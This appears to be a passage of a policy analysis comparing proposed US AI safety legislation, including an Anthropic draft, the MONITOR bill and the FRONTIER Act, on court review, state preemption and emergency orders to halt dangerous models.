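Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's draft, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft requires the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it on sale. The draft would also keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim argues that stopping a dangerous model might therefore be harder under the draft than it is today.

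Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies". After the June directive, it has good reason to want a judge involved. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, admitted that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic fears rules against itself more than a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone.

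Calvin's criticism is fair, but Congress could address it and still keep the court. It could tell judges to weigh both harms and to treat failure on a test named in the statute as sufficient evidence of danger. The draft's rigidity is harder to defend, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, and states could not fill the gap. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argues that a law overriding state rules should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

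People who fear executive power object to MONITOR because it would create the kind of approval agency that Juan Londoño warned about. Schiff's supporters can reply that a licensing law, unlike informal pressure, would at least give a rejected company a formal decision to challenge, but that wouldn't help a company still waiting for an answer.

Hashim and colleagues criticize the revised FRONTIER Act for the opposite reason, that it sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer with a poor assessment might keep selling its model as long as the danger fell short of an emergency. Defenders can answer that nobody yet knows how to write a good standard, and that states remain free to try. Bullock had already called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in a statement published by Capitol Releases, though he also saw flaws. Public Knowledge,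 a consumer group, had opposed the June draft because one clause overrode too much state law, but changed its mind after the sponsors narrowed that clause, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

Across the four cases, the texts that make it hardest to punish a critic are also the slowest to stop a pathogen. Anthropic's draft is strongest against political abuse and weakest against a real biological threat, and MONITOR is the reverse. FRONTIER's emergency order is a reasonable compromise, but 45 days is a long time to leave a provisional order in one official's hands. If developers release a new model every three months, 45 days is half of a model's time at the frontier. A 14-day order would harm a wrongly blocked developer much less. The secretary could issue one as soon as a model failed a biological test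 written into the statute, and it would lapse unless a judge extended it.
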